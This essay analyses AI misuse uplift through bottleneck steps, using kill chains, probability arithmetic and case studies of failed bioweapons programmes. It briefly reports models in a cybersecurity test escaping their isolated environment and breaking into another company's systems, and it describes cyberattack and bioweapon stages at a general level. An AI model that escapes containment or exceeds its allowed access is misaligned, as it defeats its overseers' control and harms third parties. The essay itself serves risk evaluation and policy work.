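# Bottleneck steps as the unit of AI misuse uplift

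## Harmful projects as chains of steps

Misuse uplift is the help an artificial intelligence (AI) model gives to someone who intends harm, beyond what that person could already find elsewhere. AI companies and government institutes try to measure it, mostly for cyberattacks and for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and they use the results to decide how tightly to guard a model. Much of that work starts from a simple picture of a harmful project as a chain of steps, such as gaining access to a network, in which each step must succeed before the next can matter. Most attackers can already manage some of the steps, so the danger a model adds depends on how much it helps with the others.

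Suppose an art forger paints well, has a stock of old canvases, knows a dealer who asks few questions, and has a way to move the money. But he can't write the letters in 1920s French that would document the painting's history, because he doesn't know French, and he can't answer the questions the auction house's specialist will send him about that history. A language model could draft the letters and the replies in an afternoon. If a tester assessed the model's danger in the hands of forgers by asking it to make a fake painting and sell it, the model would fail every time because it can't physically make the painting. The score of zero would be accurate, but the forger could still complete the sale with the model's help.

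Testers call that score the end-to-end success rate, the share of attempts in which a model completes the whole chain of steps. A rate of zero has no bearing on the forger, who never needed the model to paint, though most people would take it as good news. A test of the whole project may therefore show little about the danger of a model that only has to do part of it.

### Two descriptions of a cyberattack

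Computer security has the most developed vocabulary for breaking an attack into parts, and most of it predates language models. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, took the term "kill chain" from American military targeting doctrine, which runs through six stages: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The doctrine uses the word "chain" because "any one deficiency will interrupt the entire process". The three authors worked at the defence contractor Lockheed Martin, and their version for network intrusions has seven stages, in a fixed order:

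1. Reconnaissance: choosing a target and learning about it.
2. Weaponization: preparing the malicious file or program.
3. Delivery: getting it to the target, often by email.
4. Exploitation: setting the code off, through a software flaw or a person's mistake.
5. Installation: securing a lasting way back in.
6. Command and control: opening a channel to steer the machine from outside.
7. Actions on objectives: doing what the intruder came to do, typically copying data out.

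They wrote it to show defenders that an intruder has to get through all seven stages, so blocking any one of them stops the attack. Incident response at the time usually began after the break-in. Their example follows one group through three attempts in seven months. In December the defenders blocked the delivery and in doing so discovered a zero-day exploit, an attack on a flaw that nobody had yet fixed. In March the group used the same exploit with new packaging and a new delivery route, which got past the earlier defences, but another measure stopped it. By June the defenders had protections in place from weaponization through to command and control.

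Hutchins and colleagues observed that a zero-day exploit is a major improvement for an intruder, but it is wasted if the intruder reuses tools that defenders already catch at another stage. The same reasoning applies to help from an AI model. Help with a stage the attacker could already handle changes little, and so does help with a hard stage if a different one still blocks the attack. Help with the only stage that blocks the attack can allow it to succeed.

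The other standard description is ATT&CK, a catalogue that MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works for the US government, began in 2013 to record what intruders do once they are inside Windows networks. The first public version, in May 2015, had 96 techniques under 9 tactics (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, *MITRE ATT&CK*, 2018). A tactic is the reason for an action, such as getting login credentials, and a technique is a way of achieving it, such as extracting them from the operating system (MITRE, *Frequently Asked Questions*). The October 2026 version has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in the part that covers company networks, and its new entries include techniques that rely on AI (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). MITRE draws most entries from public reports of real intrusions, which keeps the catalogue close to what attackers do, but Strom and colleagues concede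 that victims never publicly report the vast majority of the incidents they discover.

The kill chain's phases come in order, while ATT&CK's tactics have no order and a single intrusion may skip some of them. Strom and colleagues call ATT&CK a "mid-level" model because the kill chain is too coarse to show which individual actions an intruder takes, and a database of software flaws is too detailed to show why anyone would use one. Finding where an attacker gets stuck takes both models. The kill chain is based on the idea that certain steps have to succeed. ATT&CK lists the alternatives at each point, which matter because an attacker who can't manage one technique may well manage another.

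The boundaries between steps are partly an editor's decision. MITRE originally treated collecting data as part of stealing it, but later made collection a separate tactic because the two happen at different times and defenders can catch them in different places. MITRE's April *Updates* record that it replaced the Defense Evasion tactic with two others, Stealth and Defense Impairment. The number of tactics rose by one even though intruders did nothing new that month.

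### Biological and nuclear threats

Analysts describe other threats in stages too. Hutchins and colleagues mention a chain for improvised bombs that runs from funding to the attack, and the US Army's seven-step account of how terrorists plan. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), a review of the field, traces a path from information gathering and design through procurement, synthesis, testing and scale-up to possible release. Nuclear weapons need fissile material, precision manufacturing, specialised facilities and the authority of a state. Carter Musheno points out in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (August 2026), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that AI can give an ordinary user none of these. A network intrusion can happen entirely on computers,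 but in biology and nuclear work a model may explain a step in full and leave the person no nearer to carrying it out.

### Bottleneck steps, actor profiles and uplift

A bottleneck step is one at which a given attacker would probably fail or be delayed for a long time without the model. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), from Google DeepMind, similarly defines a bottleneck as an attack stage that presents significant hurdles for the attacker. Which steps are bottlenecks depends on the attacker. Suppose a retired French archivist wants to sell a fake painting. She can easily write the supporting letters in period French, and she answered questions like the specialist's for thirty years, but she can't paint. The letters are a bottleneck for a forger who can't write period French, but they are routine for her, so a model that writes them perfectly doesn't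 bring her any closer to a sale.

Some steps are routine for almost everyone. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses ATT&CK tactics as the steps of an attack and assigns each a probability of success. In some of its scenarios reconnaissance arguably cannot fail, so its probability is 100%. An AI model can still improve the quality of the reconnaissance, which then raises the probability of success at a later step.

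Bottlenecks differ from person to person, so listing them requires an actor profile, which describes an attacker's skill, money, time, equipment and aims. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) offers several profiles while proposing AI capabilities that should trigger costly precautions. One is a person with a college education and a moderate amount of time and money, but no deep expertise, who wants to make a chemical or biological weapon. Another is a moderately resourced state weapons programme. Tests for the first would check whether a model can stand in for an expert adviser, while tests for the second would check whether it can help less expert staff do work that normally takes the best people in the field. A safety case, the structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable in a stated use, also needs an actor profile because the bottlenecks depend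 on the attacker.

Chan and colleagues, reviewing the field, sort attackers more broadly. In their judgment, a lone attacker gains mainly information and troubleshooting, and is still limited by his own expertise and by physical work. An organised group can pool skills and equipment to act on better information. An insider may already have passed the identity and access checks that stop other people, which makes safeguards built into the model less effective. States start from a high level and may gain less in relative terms, though a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms to a programme with specialists and advanced laboratories. This ordering is plausible, and they call for evaluations that report uplift separately for each kind of user.

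Uplift is the gain in an attacker's chance of success, speed or scale from using a model, compared with the tools already available. Chan and colleagues define capability uplift more loosely, as the ability of AI systems to perform complex research tasks faster and with less need for human expertise. This definition doesn't compare the model with existing tools, so a model could meet it while adding nothing for a person with a search engine and a good textbook.

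The measured uplift from an AI model can depend on the baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from attackers who make little or no use of AI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' own safety rules, quotes one developer's threshold, which instead counts help "beyond other publicly available research or tools". The difference between these baselines grows as public models improve. A new model might give attackers a large uplift over no AI but almost none over a free model they have had for a year. The review also criticizes the developer for promising to act on "material uplift" without specifying how much is material.

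AI can speed up a step without making it more likely to succeed. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) describes SNAP_R, a 2018 system that wrote personalized phishing messages on Twitter. In a small experiment, people clicked on its messages about as often as on a human operator's, but the system sent them much faster. Comparing only the click rates would have shown no uplift.

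### From the Misuse Chain to the ladder and the gate

Anderljung and Hazell were among the first to apply this kind of thinking to AI policy. Their Misuse Chain has three links: an attacker acquires the capabilities for a misuse, the misuse causes harm, and society responds. Each link is a place to intervene. With a fake political video, for example, a developer might restrict the model that makes it, a platform might slow its spread, and a court might punish the person who posted it. They think later interventions tend to be better targeted, because by then people can see what the attacker did with the model. They favour restricting capabilities when later measures won't suffice, the harm is large, and the restriction burdens legitimate users little.

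Anderljung and Hazell's most useful point about the first link in their Misuse Chain is that an attacker nearly always combines what the AI supplies with things it doesn't. An influence campaign on social media, for example, also needs accounts that look authentic. In 2021 two researchers showed that a drug-discovery program could list over 40,000 toxic molecules in a few hours, but the list is dangerous only to the extent that someone can make and distribute the molecules. Anderljung and Hazell suspect that controls on materials and chemical suppliers matter even more in that case than controls on the software. But their first link covers everything the attacker does before the harmful act, so the Misuse Chain can't show which of the necessary capabilities a particular attacker lacks.

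Musheno's account for CSIS deals with that directly. He pictures a gate, the threshold beyond which a specified harm becomes feasible for a specified actor, and a ladder made of the actor's expertise, money, materials, access and staff. The height of the gate stands for how hard the harm is for that actor to reach, and has nothing to do with how bad it would be. Everyone arrives with part of the ladder already built, and AI can add some of the missing rungs. An impressive skill becomes a dangerous capability, on this account, when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible route to harm. Musheno then lists six things that an evaluation should state. Here they are with the forger's case filled in:

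1. The harmful outcome and its threshold: the auction house sells the fake.
2. The actor, and what the actor already has: a skilled painter with canvases and a dealer, but no French.
3. The bottleneck that the model removes or weakens: the letters and the specialist's questions.
4. The change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise: he no longer needs a French-speaking accomplice, who might talk.
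5. The human work and physical limits that remain: he still has to paint the picture, and it still has to survive a laboratory's test of the pigments.
6. Whether the same capability helps the defence: the auction house can use a model to look for anachronisms in the letters.

The ladder comparison is slightly misleading, because a climber can stretch past one missing rung, while a forger with perfect letters but no canvas has nothing to sell. The written list avoids this problem, since an evaluator who follows it has to name the bottleneck and then say what obstacles remain.

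Musheno also describes a case that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which models in an internal cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. People had set the underlying objectives, and the models did much of the rest. It is therefore no longer safe to assume that a model tested on a whole cyberattack will score near zero. The forger's situation is more typical of projects with physical steps, and of attackers who use weaker models than the ones in that test.

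### Three kinds of test

An autonomous evaluation gives a model a task and some tools, and measures how far it gets without human help. A knowledge test scores the model's answers to written questions. A human uplift trial compares people who have the model with people who have only other resources, such as the internet.

Only the trial would have measured the forger's gain directly, by giving the model to some forgers and withholding it from others. A knowledge test would have shown that the model knew French, but not whether someone who reads no French could use that knowledge. Karnofsky similarly argues that a model that answers questions about weapons correctly may still be far from able to guide an amateur through making one. Ideally, he would want an experiment in which determined, reasonably talented people without the relevant expertise are told to produce a weapon, some with the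 model and some without. Nobody can run that experiment, so he suggests proxy tasks, which are safe laboratory tasks that stand in for the harmful steps, particularly the hardest ones.

Chan and colleagues warn against directly comparing uplift estimates from written benchmarks, computer-based analyses and laboratory trials. They want future evaluations to include separate measures of finding information, planning experiments, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovering from failure.

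## The arithmetic of supplying a missing step

The forger needed a model for only two parts of his project, the letters and the specialist's questions. Simple multiplication shows how much such help can matter.

### The product model

Suppose a project has ten steps and all of them must succeed. Call the attacker's chances at the steps a₁ to a₁₀. His chance of completing the project is the product of the ten:

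attacker alone = a₁ × a₂ × … × a₁₀

A model has its own chances at the same steps, m₁ to m₁₀, and their product is its end-to-end success rate. An attacker who has the model can take the better option at each step, so his chance becomes

attacker with model = max(a₁, m₁) × max(a₂, m₂) × … × max(a₁₀, m₁₀)

where max means the larger of the two numbers. The uplift, as a multiple, is his chance with the model divided by his chance alone. Wherever the attacker is at least as good as the model, the same number appears in both products and cancels out. The model's failures at things the attacker can already do therefore have no effect on the uplift, although every one of them lowers the end-to-end rate.

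Engineers formalised this kind of calculation in the 1970s to judge the safety of nuclear reactors, according to the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), and analysts later used similar methods to study the command of US nuclear forces. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI misuse and calls it an "AND-gate" model, because every required phase has to succeed.

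The product model assumes that the steps are independent, so how an attacker gets through one doesn't change his odds at the next. It also assumes that he has one attempt at each step and can tell whether he or the AI model is the better option. Anterola and colleagues point out that the multiplication doesn't need independence if each number is the chance of success given that every earlier step succeeded. But swapping in the AI model's number at one step and leaving the others alone does need it, and the steps of real projects may not be independent.

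### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. An attacker has a 0.9 chance of succeeding at each of eight steps and a 0.05 chance at each of the other two, his bottlenecks. Model A is poor at the eight steps but fairly good at the bottlenecks. Model B is slightly better than the attacker at the eight steps and no better at the bottlenecks.

| | Each of the eight steps | Each of the two bottlenecks | Whole project |
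|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker alone | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.11% |
| Model A alone | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.0024% |
| Attacker with A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 15.5% |
| Model B alone | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.17% |
| Attacker with B | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.17% |

Model A, working alone, would complete the project about once in 42,000 attempts, but it raises the attacker's chance of success from roughly one in 930 to better than one in seven. This is a 144-fold gain, because the model raises the chance of success on each of two steps from 0.05 to 0.6, a factor of 12 each time. Model B completes the project about 70 times as often as Model A, but raises the attacker's chance only 1.5-fold. Ranking the models by end-to-end rate would therefore put the tighter safeguards on Model B, even though Model A helps the attacker far more.

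A tester who ran each model ten times would probably see no difference between them, since both would score 0/10. Ten runs would produce no completions 99.98% of the time with Model A and about 98% of the time with Model B.

The number of steps a model can do is no better a guide to uplift. Model B beats the attacker at eight of the ten steps and Model A at two. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), an economic theory of automation, likewise argues that when the steps of a job depend on one another, the share AI can do may be a misleading predictor of its effect on the job.

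Suppose Model A could help with only one of the two bottlenecks, perhaps because the other requires hands-on skill. The attacker's chance of success would rise 12-fold, but only to 1.3%. Help with the remaining bottleneck would then raise it to 15.5%. The same 12-fold gain adds about 1 percentage point while the other bottleneck is still in place, and about 14 once it is removed.

People who think AI adds little to biological risk often rely on this arithmetic. Anterola and colleagues accept that even very large help with the stages that mostly require information may barely raise the overall chance while the physical stages stay hard. But they think laboratory automation and biological design tools are already making the physical stages easier, so they would keep checking whether that reassurance holds.

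The attacker's gain depends heavily on his ability to tell whether his own work or the model's is better at each step. If he used Model A for every step, he would succeed 0.0024% of the time, about 46 times less often than with no model. If he chose by coin toss at each step, he would succeed 0.18% of the time, a 1.6-fold gain instead of a 144-fold one. The forger has the same problem, since he can't judge whether the French letters are any good.

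The numbers are invented because good ones are hard to find, and multiplying the probabilities also multiplies their errors. If an analyst overestimates the probability of each of ten steps by 50%, the product is about 58 times too high. In *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, Bunn (2006) used one plausible set of values to calculate a 29% chance of a nuclear terrorist attack within a decade. Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, found expert estimates of the yearly chance that ranged from one in three billion to more than one in two. They conclude that such numbers are misleading, and that models are more useful for identifying what the experts disagree about.

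The uplift multiple is easier to estimate reliably than the overall chance of success. It depends only on the steps where the model is better than the attacker, so errors about the other steps cancel out. An analyst who knew nothing about the attacker's skill at the eight ordinary steps, except that he was better than Model A, could still calculate the 144-fold uplift. But she couldn't tell whether his final chance of success was 15% or a small fraction of 1%.

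### Time and cost

A model can also make a step faster or cheaper. Times add up where chances multiply, so the arithmetic is a little different. Computer scientists use a formula from 1967, Amdahl's law, which they first applied to programs that can use extra processors for only part of their work. If a part takes a fraction f of the total time and becomes s times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

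*Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in chip design, works through the case where f is 0.2 and s is 20. If a project takes 100 days and AI speeds up a part that takes 20 of them, that part shrinks to one day and the project takes 81 days, an overall speed-up of 1.235. Even if AI did that part instantly, the project would still take 80 days, so improving that part alone can't give a speed-up above 1.25. If AI instead made the other 80 days of work 20 times faster, the project would take 24 days, a speed-up of more than four.

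*One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026) extends the formula to any number of parts, each with its own speed-up. Dividing each part's share of the original time by its speed-up and adding the results gives the new time as a fraction of the old. One divided by that fraction is the overall speed-up. The same formula applies to shares of a budget. If the forger spends 80% of his money on old canvases and the dealer's cut, a free translator can save him at most 20%.

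Real savings may be even smaller than this limit allows. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) divided tasks among teams of language models and timed them. The teams gained less speed than Amdahl's law allows, even on tasks that split cleanly into separate pieces.

The law assumes a fixed amount of work, but an attacker may have no reason to keep it fixed. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) mentions the usual counterpoint, Gustafson's law, under which people can use faster tools to do more in the same time. Someone who writes phishing emails 20 times as fast might finish a given theft hardly any sooner, but he could try to rob many more people. How much he gains depends on what else limits the number of attacks.

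### Retries

The worked example allowed one attempt at each step. If an attacker can make k independent attempts at a step, each with probability p of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With twenty attempts at a 5% step, the attacker has a 64% chance of at least one success, which is slightly better than one attempt with Model A. A step with a low success rate is therefore a bottleneck only if attempts are scarce, slow or risky.

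Here is what happens to the invented example when everyone gets the same number of attempts at every step:

| Attempts per step | Attacker alone | Model A alone | Attacker with A | Gain from A | Model B alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11% | 0.0024% | 15.5% | 144-fold | 0.17% |
| 2 | 0.88% | 0.32% | 65% | 74-fold | 0.93% |
| 5 | 5.1% | 22% | 98% | 19-fold | 5.1% |
| 20 | 41% | 99% | nearly 100% | 2.4-fold | 41% |

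The gain from Model A shrinks as attempts become plentiful, because the attacker would eventually get through without it. The end-to-end ranking also reverses: with one attempt per step, Model B looks far more capable than Model A, but with five attempts, Model A completes the project more than four times as often as Model B. Retries quickly raise Model A's success rate on its many mediocre steps, while Model B still rarely gets past the two steps it can hardly do. A test that allows one try per step is therefore the most likely to miss a model like A.

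A second route to the same goal works like a second attempt. Anterola and colleagues give the example of getting into a network, which an attacker can do by tricking an employee or exploiting a software flaw. They treat some biological stages in the same way, and warn that a single small probability for such a stage understates the attacker's chance. A model can also be the second route. If the attacker in the Model A example could try each step himself and hand it to the model when he failed, his chance of success would be 21.5% instead of 15.5%.

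Attackers can retry easily in much of cybercrime. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists needing only one success and being able to choose targets among the attacker's advantages. But a failed attempt can also alert the defenders. If each failure carries a chance d that they notice and end the project, an attacker who keeps trying until he succeeds or is caught gets through the step with probability p / (p + (1 − p)d), where p is his chance of success on each attempt. When d is 0.1, an attacker with a 5% chance per attempt gets through 34% of the time, and one with a 60% chance gets through 94% of the time. When d is 0.5, the figures are 10% and 75%. The better the defenders are at noticing failures, the closer the attacker comes to having a single attempt, and the more Model A's help multiplies his chance of getting through.

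A failure can also destroy the work that came before it. If every failure sent the attacker back to the first step, he would need about 930 attempts at the whole project on average, or six or seven with Model A. Someone sending emails could make 930 attempts, but someone whose attempts each took months in a laboratory could not.

### The O-ring function

Economists used the product model before anyone applied it to AI misuse. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named his version after the O-rings on the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle had thousands of components, but it exploded because cold weather at launch made the O-rings malfunction. Kremer wanted to explain, among other things, why workers in rich countries produce so much more than workers in poor ones.

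In Kremer's model a product needs n tasks, with one worker for each. A worker's skill, q, is the share of the product's full value that survives his work on average. A q of 0.95 could describe someone who does the task perfectly 95% of the time and ruins the product the other 5%, or someone who always leaves it worth 95% of what it could be. Expected output is

E(y) = k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × n × B

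where k is the amount of capital, α sets how strongly output responds to it, and B is output per worker with one unit of capital when nobody makes a mistake. The part in brackets is the product model. Kremer also assumes that workers make their mistakes independently.

He stresses that quantity can't replace quality within a single chain of production, so two mediocre chefs can't replace a good one. A firm can't make up for one badly done task by doing more of the others, but it can run the whole process as many times as it likes, which corresponds to an attacker starting again.

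An improvement in one task is also worth more when the other tasks go well. Kremer shows that firms with skilled workers in every other post will bid the most for a skilled worker in the last one, so skilled people end up working together. For the same reason, Model A is worth most to an attacker who is already good at everything else. A less skilled attacker might have a 0.5 chance at each of the eight steps instead of 0.9. Model A still multiplies his chance of success by 144, but only to 0.14%. Model B multiplies it by 170, to 0.17%, because he has trouble with all ten steps and Model B is good at eight of them. Model B is therefore slightly more useful to him than Model A, though it hardly helps the skilled attacker, and neither model makes him likely to succeed.

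Kremer also considers production in stages, where workers can spot a mistake before anyone puts more work into the item. In his example, Rembrandt's workshop, one assistant prepared the canvas, another painted most of a figure, and if that was acceptable Rembrandt painted the face and hands. The best workers belong at the later stages, since a mistake there destroys more valuable work. By the same logic, if a failure means starting over, reliable help with a late bottleneck is worth more to an attacker than equally reliable help with an early one.

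In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb apply Kremer's function to AI and find an effect that the worked example leaves out. When a machine takes over some tasks, the worker can spend the time saved on the rest. Model B looked nearly useless to the skilled attacker because it helped only with steps he could already do. But if it saved him enough time to raise his chance at each bottleneck from 0.05 to 0.1, he would succeed 0.66% of the time, a 6-fold gain instead of a 1.5-fold one. Help with routine steps can therefore matter, though it matters less where the attacker lacks something that more time won't give him.

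### From one attack to many

The product model describes a single project. To calculate the expected harm in a year, Anterola and colleagues multiply the number of attempts by the chance that each succeeds and the harm from each success. Golden Gate Institute for AI's *Attack Chain Analyses* examines what limits the number of attempts. If criminals carry out 1,000 attacks of some kind each week, something must be stopping them from carrying out 2,000. One possibility is diminishing returns, because some steps, such as finding another company that is open to ransomware, get harder the more often attackers do them. The Institute calls a step "rate-limiting" when its returns fall steeply. The other possibility is what it calls a thermostatic effect, a reaction that grows with the number of attacks, such as retaliation.

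The Institute concludes that an advance in AI will significantly increase the rate of attacks if it helps with all the rate-limiting steps, there are no important thermostatic effects, and it doesn't help defenders to the same degree. The Institute presents these conditions as sufficient, but its reasoning also implies that the first is necessary, because any rate-limiting step that AI doesn't help with will continue to limit the number of attacks.

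A rate-limiting step need not be a bottleneck for any particular attacker. Finding a victim might be easy for the first ten attacks and very hard for the thousandth. For example, the Institute expected only marginal growth in the simplest floods of junk traffic that knock websites offline, because AI doesn't create more easily hijacked computers to send the traffic or more profitable, unprotected targets. It expected more growth in subtler floods that attackers must tailor to each website, since a model can do the tailoring. In targeted phishing, it counted five steps as bottlenecks: finding targets, writing the messages, moving through the victim's network, gaining higher privileges and identifying what to steal. A model that only writes better emails would leave most of them in place.

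Golden Gate Institute for AI's *AI and Cybersecurity* describes itself as an early, partial draft, written with a panel of security experts. It grades each step by whether a model of about GPT-4's level could do it or whether it would take an AI agent. Agents have improved a great deal since, so those forecasts are out of date, but the condition about rate-limiting steps doesn't depend on them.

The companion piece, Golden Gate Institute for AI's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium*, describes how defenders and others push back. Every attempted attack gives defenders a chance to notice a technique and block it. One of the panel's experts said that when a cheap new exploit appears, ransomware gangs scan the whole internet for vulnerable organisations, run out of victims within a couple of weeks, and go quiet until the next exploit. Attackers hesitate to use a zero-day exploit for a similar reason,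 since defenders may find the flaw and fix it. Some also fear retaliation, and a ransomware gang once apologised after an affiliate attacked a children's hospital. Victims may train their staff better, and software makers may take security more seriously.

Defenders can use the same models. CSIS's *Who Pays?* cites Anthropic's claim that large technology companies using its Mythos model found zero-day flaws five to ten times as fast as before, with over 10,000 vulnerabilities discovered within a month of its release. The Institute thinks such tools favour defenders if they find the bugs before the software is released. If the software is already in use, attackers can exploit the bugs until the fix arrives.

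In the product model, defenders who adapt lower the attacker's chance of success at a step. Suppose they harden one of the eight ordinary steps, so that the skilled attacker's chance there falls from 0.9 to 0.05. With Model A's help, his chance at that step falls only to 0.3, and his overall chance drops from 15.5% to 5.2%. Model A's mediocre skill at the step did not help him before the defenders acted. A model's uplift can therefore change after its release even though the model stays the same.

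The pushback is weaker against some kinds of help. The Institute expects AI to have a bigger impact by improving attacks than by increasing their number, because extra volume gets attacks noticed. Help with a bottleneck, like Model A's, mostly improves quality. The Institute also thinks rapid change favours attackers, who can try a new tool at once, while defenders must test theirs to avoid breaking the systems they protect. The main concern in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) is organisations that have spent little on security because they assumed nobody would bother to attack them. The paper predicts that AI will make them worth attacking and that any extra spending on defence will come late.

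### What end-to-end rates still show

An attacker with access to an AI model can hand it every step, so in the product model his chance of success is at least the AI's end-to-end success rate. Anterola and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in six of ten runs. Anyone with access to a model like that could expect to do about as well against a similar target, whatever their own skills. A high end-to-end rate is therefore sufficient evidence of danger, as long as the test resembles a real target. How much danger the model adds depends on the attacker. A gang that already succeeded half the time would gain little on each attack, while someone who would otherwise have failed at the start would owe nearly all of their chance of success to the model.

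Whole-chain tests also help check the product model. Anterola and colleagues multiplied step-by-step estimates for a similar attack and got 8.4%, about a seventh of the rate in the simulation. They leave the gap as an open question.

An attacker's chance of success can be high even when the rate is low, as the forger's case showed. A low rate is still some evidence of safety, because a model that is useless at every step always scores near zero, while only some dangerous models do. The evidence is weak because Model A, which is dangerous, also scores near zero.

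A model's low end-to-end success rate is more informative about beginners than about skilled attackers. If a person is worse than the model at every step, he does best by letting the model do everything, so his chance of success equals the model's. A low rate is therefore a reason not to worry much about such attackers. For someone who can already do most of the steps, a tester has to measure the model on the steps that person can't do.

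Even for beginners, the tester needs enough runs and a realistic budget. Anterola and colleagues calculate that two completions in ten runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. By the same method, zero completions in ten runs are compatible with a true rate as high as 31%. They also report that success in the simulated attack rose as the testers allowed more tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes), with no sign of levelling off. A model that fails all ten runs at 100 million tokens may therefore succeed for an attacker who pays for more.

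## Whether harmful projects divide into separate steps

The product model lets an analyst replace the attacker's chance of success at one step with the AI model's and leave the other steps unchanged. This works only if the steps are separate. Researchers who closely studied a terrorist group's weapons programme, state biological programmes and the design of nuclear weapons found that in all of them skill was much harder to pass on than documents.

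Much of this research is about tacit knowledge, which is skill that people gain by practice and can't easily pass on in writing. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie of the University of Edinburgh, who define explicit knowledge as anything people can put into words or symbols, and so store in a document or computer file. Tacit knowledge, by their definition, "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". A language model might still help someone acquire a skill that nobody has yet written down, by answering the right questions, but it has much less to offer if the skill can't be written down at all.

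### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with about 10,000 members in Japan, released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Few people know about its biological weapons programme, because it failed. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2011) reconstructed the programme in *Aum Shinrikyo*, a report for the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS). They drew on interviews and correspondence with former leaders of the cult, some of them on death row. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the study, writes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that nobody seems to have questioned these people in detail about the biological programme before. Japanese investigators cared more about the chemical weapons, which had killed people.

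The cult looked well prepared. It had millions of dollars and built large facilities, its chief biologist had done doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor. Between 1990 and 1993 it tried to make weapons from two kinds of bacteria and released what it had made at several sites around Tokyo. Apparently no one fell ill.

Bleek thinks the most likely explanation for Aum's failure is that the cult never had a dangerous strain of either organism, but he thinks it would have failed even with the right strains. It would probably have struggled to grow them. If it had succeeded, its members would almost certainly have exposed themselves, and their crude release methods would have made few other people ill. Bleek's step-by-step account resembles the product model, with a low probability of success at several steps, so a language model that helped Aum with only one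 of them would have made very little difference.

But the failures may have had a common cause. At the launch of the study, Danzig said, "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab". The chief biologist had trained on viruses and lacked that feel, which could have hurt him at several steps at once. Suppose lacking one skill limits an attacker's chance of success at each of three steps to 0.05, and gaining it would raise each chance to 0.6. An analyst who thought the skill mattered at only one step would expect a 12-fold gain in the overall chance of success, but the real gain would be 12 × 12 × 12, or 1,728-fold. The product model can account for this only if the analyst identifies the skills each step requires.

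The same cult, with the same leader and money, did manage to make sarin, and its attacks in 1994 and 1995 killed 20 people and made thousands ill. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reported Danzig's explanation that someone with suitable training can follow a chemical recipe, whereas working with bacteria takes experience. The amount of tacit knowledge a project needs therefore depends on the technology, even within a single organisation.

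Aum is only one case, and Bleek warns that it is an unusually strange one. He attributes much of the failure to bungling, so a more careful group might do better. The evidence also comes largely from memories of events nearly two decades earlier, and Danzig and colleagues say they are particularly grateful to one insider, Tomomasa Nakagawa. The study's witnesses came from Aum's leadership, whose members had often exaggerated the progress of their projects to please the cult's head, Shoko Asahara.

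### State biological programmes

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who teaches biodefence at George Mason University, studied programmes with much better scientists. She and a colleague interviewed former members of the US and Soviet biological weapons programmes, including technicians, managers and administrators as well as researchers. *Barriers to bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley 2012) argued that a programme with the information and expertise to make a weapon can still fail, because success also depends on intangible factors.

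The most useful example in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* for the question of separate steps is a pair of transfers within the Soviet Union. A Russian institute designed an anthrax weapon and a smallpox weapon, which other facilities were supposed to produce. The institute sent extensive protocols and samples, but the staff who received them couldn't make either weapon until the designers came to help in person. At Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, it took five years to produce the anthrax weapon. The visiting scientists closed the gaps in knowledge, but adapting the process to the site took three additional years of experiments, and the resulting weapon differed from the original.

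This should have been an easy case. One organisation had finished the design, wanted the other to succeed, and handed over everything it could write down. A terrorist with a language model would presumably get less written information, but he might get more from conversation, since a model, unlike a written protocol, can answer questions at any hour.

In *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes Vector, a Soviet facility that opened in the 1970s with leading virologists from the local university. The virologists spent about five years learning weapons work, with training from specialists at another institute. American scientists, who had no such teachers, told her they needed about two decades to feel they knew enough. The difference suggests that experienced teachers save a lot of time, although the two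 programmes ran in different periods and the American figure is based on how confident the scientists felt.

She divides tacit knowledge into several kinds. Personal knowledge belongs to an individual, who may not know he has it. Communal knowledge belongs to a team, and no single member holds all of it, so it tends to disappear when the team breaks up. Organisations also have working habits that help or prevent learning. Kathleen Vogel, who has written with her on the social context of biological weapons proliferation, proposed her own framework for assessing such threats in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013).

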